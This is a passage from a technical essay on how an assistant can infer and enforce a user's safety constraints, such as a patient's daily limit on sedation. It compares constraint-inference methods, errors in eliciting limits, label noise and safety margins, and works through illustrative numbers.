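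These results seem to contradict Hugessen and colleagues' claim that the simpler approach loses nothing in transfer, but both can be right because the two groups use the learned correction differently. Yue and colleagues kept it as a fixed part of the reward, whereas Hugessen and colleagues would take it out of the reward and impose it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. For Anna, the assistant could learn with two loops, provided that it then forbids Strong instead of subtracting 6.5 points from it.

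The conversion has a risk that Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments do not test. A correction can explain the diary just by keeping None from scoring higher than Mild, so the program might also subtract 3 points from None. This penalty is harmless as part of the reward, but as a constraint with a limit of zero it would forbid None, leaving the assistant with no permitted treatment if Mild ran out. Yue and colleagues' conditions for a learned cost prevent this, because they allow an action to have a higher cost than the demonstrator's only if it also has a higher reward.

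*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two demonstrators share limits on averages, there may be no single penalty that explains both demonstrators' behavior. Suppose two patients share an average limit of 6 hours, and every treatment gives the second patient twice as much relief as it gives the first. Both do best with Strong on 60% of days and None on the rest. A reward can make that mixture optimal only if Strong and None score equally, which requires a penalty of 10 points for the first patient and 20 for the second. A penalty above 20 points would stop both patients from ever taking Strong, which is correct for a hard refusal but not for an average limit.

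### What the diary leaves open

Even a perfect algorithm could not recover Anna's exact limit from her diary because the diary, like labels for the existing treatments, only shows that the limit is between 5 and 10 hours. A patient in so little pain that she never takes anything reveals even less. She gives up no relief by staying away from her limit, so her behaviour only shows that the limit is at least zero.

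The upper bound is also less certain than the lower one. Inferring that Anna's limit is at least 5 hours requires assuming only that her own choices were acceptable to her. Inferring that it is below 10 requires assuming that she could have taken Strong, knew what it did, and gave relief the same weight as the reward function does. If Strong also ruined her appetite, she might avoid it without having any limit on sedation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so methods for inferring constraints generally assume a known reward. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose designer wrote the reward, but less so for Anna, because nobody wrote hers.

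Choosing the smallest constraint that fits the data also means choosing the most permissive limit. If Anna's limit could be anywhere between 5 and 10 hours of sedation a day, the smallest constraint forbids only days with 10 hours or more, so the assistant would give her a new treatment with 9 hours of sedation.

The program may also learn the wrong kind of limit. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* presents a method for learning limits that the demonstrator respects on average across episodes. Suppose half of Anna's days had 3 hours of sedation and half had 6. Her average is 4.5 hours, and a program that treated this as her limit would allow Strong on 45% of days. To learn a daily limit, the program has to use her highest daily total instead of her average.

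### Safe mixtures of demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues avoid guessing the reward. They consider several demonstrators who want different things but respect the same constraints, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. The method assumes only that each demonstrator was safe.

The program describes each demonstrated policy πᵢ by a list **f**(πᵢ) of expected totals, such as hours of sedation and hours of nausea. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, but it does not know the weights, the limits or how many constraints there are. Suppose the features of a new policy π are a weighted average of the demonstrators' features, with non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. For any cost *J* with limit ξ,

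$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, J(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \xi = \xi$$

So the new policy is safe too. All such policies form the safe set. Their features fill the convex hull of the demonstrations' features, which is the smallest convex region that contains those features. The program can describe this region with linear inequalities and pass them to an ordinary constrained learning algorithm.

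Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe. For every policy outside the set, some combination of rewards and constraints fits the demonstrations but makes that policy unsafe. For example, if two patients under the same limit average 3 and 5 hours of sedation, the safe set contains policies that average from 3 to 5 hours. A policy that averages 5.5 hours is outside the set because the limit might be exactly 5. A policy with no sedation is also outside because there might be a minimum. A designer who knows that less sedation is always acceptable can add the policies that average less than 3 hours.

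The guarantee applies to averages, so the safe set can include giving Strong on half of all days even if no demonstrator ever had more than 5 hours in a day. Counting the days above 5 hours solves this here too. That count is zero for every demonstrator, so it must be zero for every policy in the set, and the program has in effect learned a daily limit of 5 hours.

In grid worlds where the constraints restricted how often an agent could visit certain cells, the method always returned safe policies. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not, even though one of them was given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, the demonstrations came from cars that turned left or right at an intersection, and the agent then had to drive straight on. It drove safely, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to do the task well. With few demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes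 failed to find a policy inside the set, and the car waited before the intersection. The demonstrations were synthetic, so the tests do not show how well the method handles human mistakes.

All of this assumes that the demonstrators share the same limits. If the designer adds Ben's diary to Anna's, and Ben takes Strong every day, the safe set extends to 10 hours and includes the treatment that Anna refuses.

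### Separating shared constraints from individual preferences

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, a method that Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, tries to learn what a group of demonstrators have in common and how they differ. It assumes *K* types of demonstrator, each with its own weights **w**ₖ for the objectives, and one set *C* of states that nobody may enter. The probability of observing a trajectory ξ, meaning one sequence of states and actions, is

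$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(\xi)}}{Z_k} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \qquad P(\xi)=0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of type *k*, φ(ξ) lists how much of each objective the trajectory contains, and *Z*ₖ makes the probabilities of all permitted trajectories sum to 1. The program estimates which type produced each trajectory and adjusts each type's weights to fit. It then forbids the unvisited state whose exclusion would most raise the likelihood of the data. It keeps adding forbidden states until the gain is too small, and repeats the cycle several times.

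The result depends heavily on what gain counts as too small. Shah and colleagues cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2 for the gain in average log-likelihood per trajectory. In Anna's diary, forbidding Strong raises this average by about 6, and then forbidding None raises it by another 0.018. With a threshold of 0.05, the method therefore correctly forbids only Strong, but with a threshold of 0.01 it also forbids None.

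They tested the method on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One type of demonstrator liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. The program received ten trajectories from each type, shuffled and without labels. It recovered both preferences and the water cells, but it also marked some dry cells as forbidden because no demonstrator had visited them. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method.

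Telling the two types apart contributed little to this accuracy. When Shah and colleagues treated all the trajectories as coming from a single type, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0233 with two types, and it varied between runs by more than 0.03. Both older methods assume a known reward, so the improvement may come mostly from learning the weights at all. The designer also has to choose the number of types in advance.

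For Anna and Ben, the main problem is that the program can forbid only states that no demonstrator visited. Ben takes Strong, so the program can never forbid it. Instead, it has to account for Anna's avoidance of Strong by giving her a large weight on sedation, which enough relief would outweigh.

### A consensus set by the most permissive user

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, May 2026) learns shared constraints from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Its model gives each user a personal reward and subtracts a large shared penalty *K* for any unsafe action. If *K* is large enough, all users prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. For example, if personal rewards for a day of treatment range from −10 to 10, any *K* above 20 is enough, because the worst safe day then scores higher than the best unsafe one.

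Lin and Brown group the comparisons by user, infer the different goals behind them and learn a policy, or skill, for each goal. A higher-level policy then chooses among the skills at every step to maximise the reward for a new task. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, any sequence of skills does too. If a program instead learned one reward from everyone's comparisons and added it to the new task's reward, the learned reward would also contain the users' personal goals, and a group that supplied most of the data would dominate it.

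On six simulated tasks, this reduced safety violations to 2–3% of those of an agent trained on the task reward alone. The agent scored 92–93% on a scale from a random policy (0%) to one trained with the true safety penalty (100%). When one goal accounted for ten times as much data as each of the others, violations stayed at or below 4%. However, the comparisons came from formulas that gave all users exactly the same safety rule, and Lin and Brown say it is still an open question whether real people's answers have this structure.

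In an appendix, they extend the idea to users who agree on what is costly but have different limits. They define the consensus as the most permissive user's limit, since everyone dislikes trajectories that exceed it. If Farah refuses more than 2 hours of sedation a day, Anna more than 6 and George more than 12, the consensus limit is 12 hours.

| Sedation in a day | Farah, at most 2 | Anna, at most 6 | George, at most 12 | Consensus, at most 12 |
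|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (None) | accepts | accepts | accepts | allowed |
| 5 hours (Mild) | refuses | accepts | accepts | allowed |
| 10 hours (Strong) | refuses | refuses | accepts | allowed |
| 14 hours | refuses | refuses | refuses | forbidden |

The consensus forbids only what all three refuse, so it protects neither Farah nor Anna. If the new task rewards relief, the higher-level policy earns more reward by using the skill it learned from George, and Anna gets Strong. Adding users can raise the consensus limit but never lower it. If one patient in ten has no limit, a random group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such patient and therefore having no consensus limit.

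The agent can exceed even George's limit by switching between skills that each respect it, as with policies that change at noon. Lin and Brown acknowledge this and suggest switching less often. If the agent keeps one skill for the whole day, the total stays within 12 hours, but the agent can adapt less to the new task.

### When pooling is legitimate

Taking the highest limit makes sense if everyone shares the same limit. Suppose sedation becomes dangerous after the same number of hours for every patient. If Farah, Anna and George have safely had 2, 6 and 12 hours, George's record shows that the dangerous level is above 12 hours for all of them. But if the limit is how much sedation each patient will accept, George's record can't be used to infer Anna's limit. The data and the calculation are the same in both cases, so the designer has to know where the limit comes from.

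Pooling is therefore legitimate for constraints that come from outside the users, such as walls, traffic laws or a hospital's maximum dose. For personal refusals, every way of combining the three limits gives at least one user the wrong limit. The average, 6.7 hours, is too high for Farah and Anna. The strictest limit, 2 hours, violates no one's refusal, but it rules out Mild for Anna and leaves her in pain.

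The designer can check whether users share a limit by looking for an option that one user accepts and another refuses. Safety labels show such disagreements directly if the program records who gave each label. Lin and Brown acknowledge that differences in safety criteria become more likely as the number of users grows.

A hospital can combine a shared maximum with each patient's own limit by enforcing whichever is lower. If the shared maximum is 12 hours of sedation per day and Anna's own limit is 6, her limit applies. Other patients' data can still help the assistant learn Anna's limit. For instance, if the assistant learns from the data that people usually think of sedation in hours per day, it only has to ask her for the number.

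Shah and colleagues propose applying their method to cancer treatment. Toxicity limits and eligibility rules would be shared constraints, and the choice between longer survival and fewer side effects would be an individual preference. A patient who refuses a particular side effect, whatever the benefit, does not fit this division. Her refusal is as strict as a toxicity limit but applies only to her, and the method would record it as a weight.

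## How elicitation errors change the constraint

The assistant can misunderstand Anna in four ways. It can record the wrong limit, such as 10 hours instead of 6. It can record the right limit but use the wrong cost function, the rule for calculating each day's hours of sedation. It can leave out another objective she wants to limit. It can also record her refusal as a weight, so that enough relief will override it.

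A permissive error makes the learned constraint looser than Anna's own, so she may get a treatment she refuses. A restrictive error makes it tighter, so she may not get a treatment she would have accepted. In the table, the right choice is always Mild.

| Error | What the assistant records | Treatment it chooses | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | A limit of 10 hours | Strong | Permissive |
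| Wrong limit | A limit of 4.9 hours | None | Restrictive |
| Wrong cost function | 6 hours of sedation for Strong | Strong | Permissive |
| Wrong cost function | 7 hours of sedation for Mild | None | Restrictive |
| Missing objective | Nothing about confusion | A new drug that leaves Anna confused | Permissive |
| Refusal as a weight | 0.9 points per hour | Strong | Permissive |
| Refusal as a weight | 1.4 points per hour | None | Restrictive, until a drug gives enough relief |

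### A wrong limit

Suppose the limit applies to every day and the assistant uses the same one of the three treatments throughout. An estimate of 9 hours is 3 hours too high but does no harm, because no treatment causes between 6 and 9 hours of sedation. If the estimate is 10 hours, the assistant chooses Strong and exceeds Anna's limit by 4 hours every day. An estimate of 4.9 hours is 1.1 hours too low, but it rules out Mild and leaves her with no relief.

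The harm therefore depends on the available treatments as well as the size of the error. A designer who tests the assistant today will find nothing wrong with an estimate of 9 hours. But if the hospital later adds a treatment with 7 points of relief and 8 hours of sedation, the assistant will choose it and exceed Anna's limit by 2 hours a day.

With an average limit and mixing, no such gap absorbs the error. If the estimated limit is *m* hours, the best policy gives Strong on a share *m*/10 of days and None on the rest, so sedation averages exactly *m* hours. An overestimate of half an hour puts average sedation half an hour over the true limit, and an underestimate of half an hour reduces relief by half a point. If the estimate is right on average and equally likely to be too high or too low, the policy breaks the limit about half the time.

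The next table compares the two cases when the estimate has a normally distributed error around the true limit of 6 hours.

| Outcome | Standard deviation of 1 hour | Standard deviation of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit: Mild, the right choice | 84% | 67% |
| Daily limit: None | 16% | 31% |
| Daily limit: Strong | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Average limit: breach | 50% | 50% |
| Average limit: mean size of a breach | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |

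For the daily limit, nearly all the harm is restrictive, but only because Mild is close to the true limit and Strong is far above it. If the assistant could adjust the dose freely and every extra hour of sedation brought more relief, the best dose would use up the whole estimated limit, so any overestimate would cause a daily breach of the true limit.

For average limits, the inequality behind Lagrangian training implies that loosening a limit by *e* raises the best achievable reward by at most λ\**e*, where λ\* is the optimal multiplier. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses a bound of this kind to compare a limit tightened by Δ with one loosened by Δ, and the best rewards under the two differ by at most 2Δλ\*. In the treatment example, λ\* is 1, and limits of 5 and 7 hours give 5 and 7 points of relief, the largest difference the bound allows. In *Primal-Dual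 Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the corresponding bound grows in proportion to the number of limits.

These bounds cover only the reward, not the harm a breach does to the user. They also don't apply to Anna's daily limit without mixing, where lowering the estimate from 5 hours to 4.9 loses 4 points at once.

### Choosing among many noisy estimates

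Even with the right limit, the assistant may estimate a policy's sedation badly. Suppose a policy truly causes 7 hours, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The policy passes Anna's limit of 6 if the estimate is at least an hour too low, which happens 16% of the time. With 20 such policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

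$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 97\%$$

On average about three pass. If they all give more relief than any policy within the limit, the assistant will choose one of them.

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) calls this a case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option that looks best to be worse than it looks. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the filter favours policies whose estimates happen to be too low. In the example, the policies that pass have an average estimate of about 5.5 hours, which is 1.5 hours below their true average. A designer who checked the estimates on randomly chosen policies would not notice the problem.

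An error in the limit is different because all the policies share it. If the assistant knows that each policy causes 7 hours but its estimate of the limit has the same random error, all 20 pass or fail together, and the chance that any pass stays at 16%. Adding policies can still make a wrong limit more harmful if some of the new ones fall between the true limit and the recorded one.

More data on each policy reduces the problem. Kim and Jang estimate the probability that a policy exceeds its budget from independent samples of its cost. By the inequality they use, 1,000 samples give an estimate for a single policy within 4.3 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. For 20 policies, all the estimates are within 5.8 points at the same confidence level. A rule that allows a policy to exceed its budget on 5% of days could therefore admit one that exceeds it on almost 11%. This guarantee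 requires samples from the true distribution of costs, so more samples from a biased model would not help.

### A wrong cost function

A wrong limit makes the assistant either too strict about every treatment or too lenient about every treatment. A wrong cost function can overstate the sedation from Mild and understate it from Strong, so that the assistant rejects the treatment Anna wants and accepts the one she refuses. If the assistant has to learn both the costs and the limit from safety labels, it can't fully separate the two errors, because doubling the limit and every cost leaves all the labels unchanged.

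One common way of learning costs makes errors only by being too restrictive. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator labels stretches of behaviour, calling a stretch unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The label doesn't show which state was unsafe, so the program applies it to every state in the stretch. It then treats a state as unsafe if that state occurs more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

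Suppose Anna takes a harmless nausea tablet, mostly on days when she also takes Strong. If the tablet appears on eight unsafe days and two safe ones, the program will forbid it. The program will never treat an unsafe state as safe, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe stretch. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, so a policy that keeps learned costs within the limit also keeps true costs within it. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and cover every state.

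To make the agent less cautious, Chirra and colleagues propose raising the limit by a constant δ. In a simulated car task, higher values of δ improved performance. But the guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the amount by which the cost is overestimated, which the designer doesn't know. A larger δ makes the constraint too permissive instead of too restrictive.

The assistant can misjudge the risk of breaking a daily limit even if its cost function is right about every step. Suppose Anna takes two doses a day, each with an even chance of causing 4 hours of sedation or none. If the doses act independently, both cause sedation on 25% of days, and the total of 8 hours breaks her limit. If the effect of both doses depends on how well she slept, they both cause sedation on 50% of days. The daily average is 4 hours in both cases, and each dose on its own has the same chance of causing sedation.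 Kim and Jang use an example of this form to prove that separate estimates for each step cannot determine the probability of a breach, so the assistant has to learn from whole-day totals.

### Correct rankings, underestimated costs

A learned cost function can rank and label every day correctly and still be too permissive when the limit applies to an average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) identifies this problem in the Bradley-Terry model. Safety labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack, so a learned cost above zero means that a day is over the limit, but the labels don't record how far over it is.

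For example, a drug might cause 5 hours of sedation on most days and 20 hours on the rest, for a patient whose limit is an average of 6 hours a day.

| Kind of day | Share of days | True hours above the limit | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | −1 | −1 |
| Bad | 10% | 14 | 4 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The learned costs rank the two kinds of day correctly and give each the correct sign. The drug causes 6.5 hours of sedation on average, which is too much, but its average learned cost is negative, so the assistant treats it as acceptable.

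Training does little to correct this. When a day labelled unsafe has a learned cost of *C*, the label pushes the cost up with a strength of 1/(1 + *e*^*C*). The strength is 0.5 at the limit (*C* = 0), 0.018 at a cost of 4 and less than one in a million at a cost of 14. Once the program gives a day a high probability of being unsafe, the label has almost no further effect on its cost. Comparisons also lose their effect once the program gives a high probability to one of the two days being worse.

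Li and colleagues argue that standard models tend to learn roughly symmetric cost distributions. True costs in robot tasks are often heavy-tailed, with a few episodes having far higher costs than the rest, because one collision can lead to several others. In those cases, the models underestimate the average cost.

Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width δ above the limit. For an episode labelled unsafe, training uses

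$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-\delta)}}$$

so the program has to assign a cost well above δ before it counts as confident. The rule for safe episodes stays the same. With δ = 1, the upward push at a cost of 4 rises from 0.018 to 0.047. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher cost at every later step of training. The learned distribution therefore has more weight above any positive level.

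The proof doesn't show that the tail reaches its true length. It treats each episode's cost as a number that training adjusts directly from the episode's safety label. In that setting, the same reasoning implies that the dead zone adds less than δ to the cost of any unsafe episode, however extreme. In the table, δ = 1 would raise the cost of a bad day from 4 to less than 5, and the average would still be below −0.4, so the drug would still pass. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the dead zone corrects the average well enough.

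### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with 20,000 questions per method. A program answered the questions using the true costs. The table shows the average true cost over five training runs, with results for the method of Chirra and colleagues in the last column.

| Task | Limit | Training on true costs | Standard model | Dead zone | Chirra and colleagues |
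|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 3.26 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 3.66 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 4.05 |
| Goal (reaching a target) | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push (moving a box) | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button (pressing buttons) | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

With the standard model, the agent exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. On Button it went over by 27%, although its learned cost averaged −0.51, just inside the learned limit of zero. A designer who monitored only the learned cost would have thought the agent safe. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since 82% of its predictions on this task were correct, compared with 80% for the dead-zone model.

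The standard model stayed within its limit on Walker2d. In another test, where every task had a limit of 20, it exceeded the limit on all six, though by only 0.43 on Walker2d. The evidence of this is clearest for the three navigation tasks, Goal, Push and Button. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the excess was smaller than the spread between runs.

The method of Chirra and colleagues was far too cautious on Button, where its reward was −2.01, compared with 8.96 for training on true costs. But Li and colleagues gave it labels for whole trajectories. In their own tests on navigation tasks, Chirra and colleagues labelled individual states. On a version of Goal, their agent reached an average cost of 35 with a limit of 40, and earned almost as much reward as the best agent that knew the costs. Much of the excess caution on Button therefore probably comes from the coarser labels.

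The dead zone also lowers reward. On Push, the agent earned 3.20, compared with 4.09 for the standard model and 4.77 for training on true costs. The true cost depends heavily on δ. On Goal, with a limit of 20, it was 28.05 with δ = 0, 27.46 with δ = 0.1, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. Li and colleagues could see that 1 was a good value because they knew the true costs, but a designer who has to learn the costs from a user can't make that comparison.

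The method partly solves this by collecting new labels while the agent trains and using them to adjust δ. The aim is to match the share of episodes the model predicts to be unsafe to the share the user labels unsafe. This depends on continued access to the user. Without the second stage of labelling, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit. Matching the shares corrects how often the agent exceeds the limit but not by how much, so the average cost may still be wrong.

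A simpler remedy is to lower the limit by hand. Li and colleagues trained the standard model on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the trade-off between reward and cost was worse than with the dead zone. They also object that when the limit is implicit in a user's labels, the designer has no number to lower. Choosing a safety margin or an initial δ raises the same difficulty.

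Li and colleagues attribute the better results to a learned cost distribution that is closer to the true one, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the navigation tasks, models with closer distributions did end up closer to the limit. In a driving task with a blocked road, however, the two models' distributions were almost equally far from the true one (5.9 and 6.0), and only the standard model exceeded the limit.

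These results all concern limits on averages. For Anna's daily limit, the assistant needs to know only which days exceed 6 hours, and the learned costs for the drug with bad days show this correctly. If the assistant counts those days and allows none, it will reject the drug, however much it underestimates the hours on them. Anna is more at risk when the model misjudges whether a day exceeds her limit.

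### Missing objectives and refusals recorded as weights

Suppose Anna also refuses any treatment that leaves her confused, but the assistant records only relief and sedation. A new drug gives 8 points of relief with 4 hours of sedation and leaves her confused every afternoon. It beats Mild on both recorded objectives, so the assistant chooses it. Lowering the sedation limit would not help, because any limit that excludes the new drug also excludes Mild.

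This permissive error can lead to a restrictive one. If Anna refuses the drug and the assistant assumes sedation is the reason, it will conclude that her limit is below 4 hours and stop offering Mild. Her answers now look contradictory, because she has accepted a day with 5 hours and refused one with 4. A program that treats contradictions as noise will settle on some compromise between them, but a designer will discover the missing objective by asking Anna why she refused.

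A program that receives only overall preferences is likely to mistakenly record a refusal as a weight. Lin and Brown point out that Safe RLHF and inverse constrained reinforcement learning need someone to separate the task from safety in advance.

The weight fitted to Anna's comparisons, about 1.4 points of relief per hour of sedation, is restrictive at first because it leads the assistant to choose None. The same weight becomes permissive if the hospital introduces a drug with 15 points of relief and 10 hours of sedation, which scores 15 − 14 = 1 and beats None.

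### Errors in weights and errors in limits

For a user without a limit, a small error in a weight does little damage. Let *w* be the user's true weight on sedation and *ŵ* the recorded one. Suppose treatment *A* is really best, but the assistant chooses *B*. Since *B* scores at least as high as *A* under the recorded weight, the user's loss satisfies

$$(r_A - w s_A) - (r_B - w s_B) \;\le\; (\hat{w} - w)(s_A - s_B)$$

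where *r* is relief and *s* is sedation. The three treatments differ by at most 10 hours, so an error of 0.1 in the weight costs at most 1 point. If Ben's true weight were 0.95 and the assistant recorded 1.05, he would get None instead of Strong and lose half a point. Small errors change the choice only when the user finds the two options almost equally good.

A hard limit has no such protection, because utility drops suddenly at the limit. If the estimate of Anna's limit rises from 9.9 to 10 hours, the assistant switches from her best treatment to her worst.

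This difference also matters for how a program models mistakes. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) assumes that users compare options by their true utilities plus random noise. In such a model, people mostly confuse options that they value almost equally, and those mistakes lose little utility. But Anna might remember a day with 6.5 hours of sedation as one with 6 and accept it. Her utilities for the two days may be far apart, so the model would give this mistake a low probability.

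The same paper argues that people find it harder to score an option than to compare two, and that their scores may shift with their mood or the weather. It therefore relies on comparisons, which can reveal how much weight a user gives each objective but not the user's limits.

### Inconsistent users

Most experiments on inconsistent answers use simulated users. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) randomly reversed some of a user's comparisons while three algorithms searched for the user's preferred compromise. The reversals hardly affected two of the algorithms. The third worked well with a few reversals but did worse with many.

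Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, test mistakes about the task and mistakes about safety separately. Their method learns a policy from comparisons of task performance and from labels that mark segments of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They reversed 30% of the safety labels in one test and 30% of the comparisons in another. The table shows the cost, scaled so that the limit is 1, followed by the reward.

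| Task | No errors | 30% of safety labels reversed | 30% of comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 0.09, 0.19 | 1.49, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| Ball moving in a circle | 0.03, 0.22 | 0.49, 0.32 | 0.30, 0.18 |
| Drone flying forwards | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.09 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.72, 0.54 | 1.41, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.18 |

Wrong comparisons mainly reduced the reward, and the cost stayed within the limit in every task. Wrong safety labels raised the cost in three tasks and pushed it over the limit in two. The contrast was clearest for the circling drone. Wrong comparisons reduced its reward by two thirds and made it safer, while with wrong labels its reward rose slightly and its cost exceeded the limit.

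Random errors in safety labels may loosen the constraint because of the mix of safe and unsafe examples. For the running ball, under the strictest of three limits, the data contained 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones. Reversing 30% of the labels marks about 4,790 unsafe segments as safe and leaves only about 2,830 safe ones correctly labelled, so some 63% of the "safe" labels are wrong. For the drone flying forwards, most segments were safe, and the same calculation puts the share of wrong "safe" labels at 24%. The drone task was the only one of the four in which wrong labels did not raise the cost. Four tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, but a designer who collects labels mainly on unacceptable days should expect careless answers to loosen the constraint.

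The other methods that Gong and colleagues tested responded less regularly to label noise. For the drone flying forwards, the cost of an adaptation of Safe RLHF fell from 3.12 with correct labels to 0.76 with 30% of them reversed. Noise doesn't always make an agent more dangerous, especially one that was already far over its limit.

Errors in numerical rewards can also affect safety. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), raising the noise in reward annotations from 0% to 30% increased the baseline methods' average number of safety violations from 6.2 to 23.4, with more than 40 in some runs. The paper's method, which accounts for uncertainty in the feedback, averaged 0.4 violations at the highest noise level.

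Li and colleagues acknowledge that their dead-zone method assumes consistent feedback. In a test on Goal, they reversed some of the comparisons and measured how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one. With 10% reversed, the distance was 36.8 with the dead zone and 60.1 with the standard model. With 30% reversed, the distances were 82.8 and 79.6, so the dead zone no longer helped. They don't report true costs for this test, so we can't tell whether the agent would still have stayed within its limit.

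Random reversals are also a mild kind of error because, unlike a consistent bias, they partly cancel out as the program collects more answers. If drowsiness consistently makes Anna underestimate the length of her sedation by an hour, she will label days with 6.9 hours as acceptable, and every further label will reinforce the assistant's estimate that her limit is 7.

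## Protecting the user when the limit is uncertain

When the assistant has only an estimate of Anna's limit, the simplest way to protect her is to enforce a limit stricter than the estimate. If the designer knows how large the error tends to be, they can calculate how much stricter the limit should be.

### A safety margin

Suppose again that the limit applies to average sedation, that the assistant may mix Strong and None, and that the estimate has a normally distributed error around the true 6 hours. An assistant that uses up the whole estimated limit breaks the true one half the time. If the designer first subtracts a margin *k*, average sedation is 6 hours plus the error minus *k*, so it exceeds 6 only when the error is larger than *k*:

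$$\mathbb{P}(\text{breach}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{error} > k) = 1-\Phi(k/\sigma)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With σ = 1 hour, a margin of 1.645 hours cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 5%. In this example, each hour of sedation gives one point of relief, so mean relief falls from 6 points to about 4.36. A margin of 2.33 hours cuts the chance to 1% and mean relief to 3.67 points.

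The 5% is a proportion of patients, not of days. If the hospital used this margin for many patients like Anna, about one in 20 would get a policy with too much sedation on average, and would stay on it until someone corrected the estimate. The excess in those cases averages about 0.4 hours, half of what it was without the margin.

For a daily limit and fixed treatments, the same margin does Anna more harm than good. Mild passes only if the estimate is at least 6.645 hours, which happens 26% of the time instead of 84%. Anna would go without relief in the other 74% of cases, in exchange for removing a 3 in 100,000 chance that she gets Strong. The designer should therefore check which treatments a margin rules out before choosing it.

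The calculation also assumes that the error averages zero and that the designer knows its standard deviation. If Anna tends to overstate her limit by an hour, the margin of 1.645 hours leaves a 26% chance of a breach. If instead the standard deviation is really 2 hours, the chance is 21%. Repeating the questions helps the designer estimate the standard deviation but does not reveal a bias.

A margin cannot correct a cost function that has the wrong shape. Li and colleagues, who proposed the dead zone, point out that an unknown constraint consists of a cost function and a threshold, and a margin changes only the threshold. Changing the threshold is enough if the assistant records 80% of the true hours for every treatment, because a limit of 4.8 recorded hours then enforces the true limit of 6. But if it records 5.5 hours for Mild and 5.2 for Strong, any limit that allows Mild also allows Strong.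 A margin of 0.6 hours would rule out only Mild, and a margin of 1 hour would rule out both.

### Learning the limit while acting

A fixed margin gives up relief for as long as it stays in place, but an assistant that keeps collecting information can shrink the margin as its estimate of the limit improves. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies an agent that starts without knowing its rewards, costs or limits and observes a noisy sample of each at every step. The algorithm estimates the limit by averaging samples from a recent window of episodes. The oldest samples drop out, but the window grows during training, so the estimate still becomes more precise.

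The algorithm then calculates a margin ζ that covers the error with high probability and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* after *N* samples. For a maximum like Anna's, subtracting ζ from the estimate gives a pessimistic limit and adding it gives an optimistic one. Either can serve as the limit in a version of Lagrangian training. Zuo and He also propose a blend of the two:

$$m_\tau = \tau\, m_{\text{optimistic}} + (1-\tau)\, m_{\text{pessimistic}}, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

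With an estimate centred on 6 hours, a standard deviation of 1 hour and ζ = 1.645, the blend has these effects on Anna's average limit:

| τ | Average enforced limit (hours) | Chance of a breach | Mean relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pessimistic) | 4.36 | 5% | 4.36 |
| 0.25 | 5.18 | 21% | 5.18 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 50% | 6 |
| 1 (optimistic) | 7.64 | 95% | 7.64 |

A setting of 0.5 sounds like a cautious compromise, but it removes the margin altogether.

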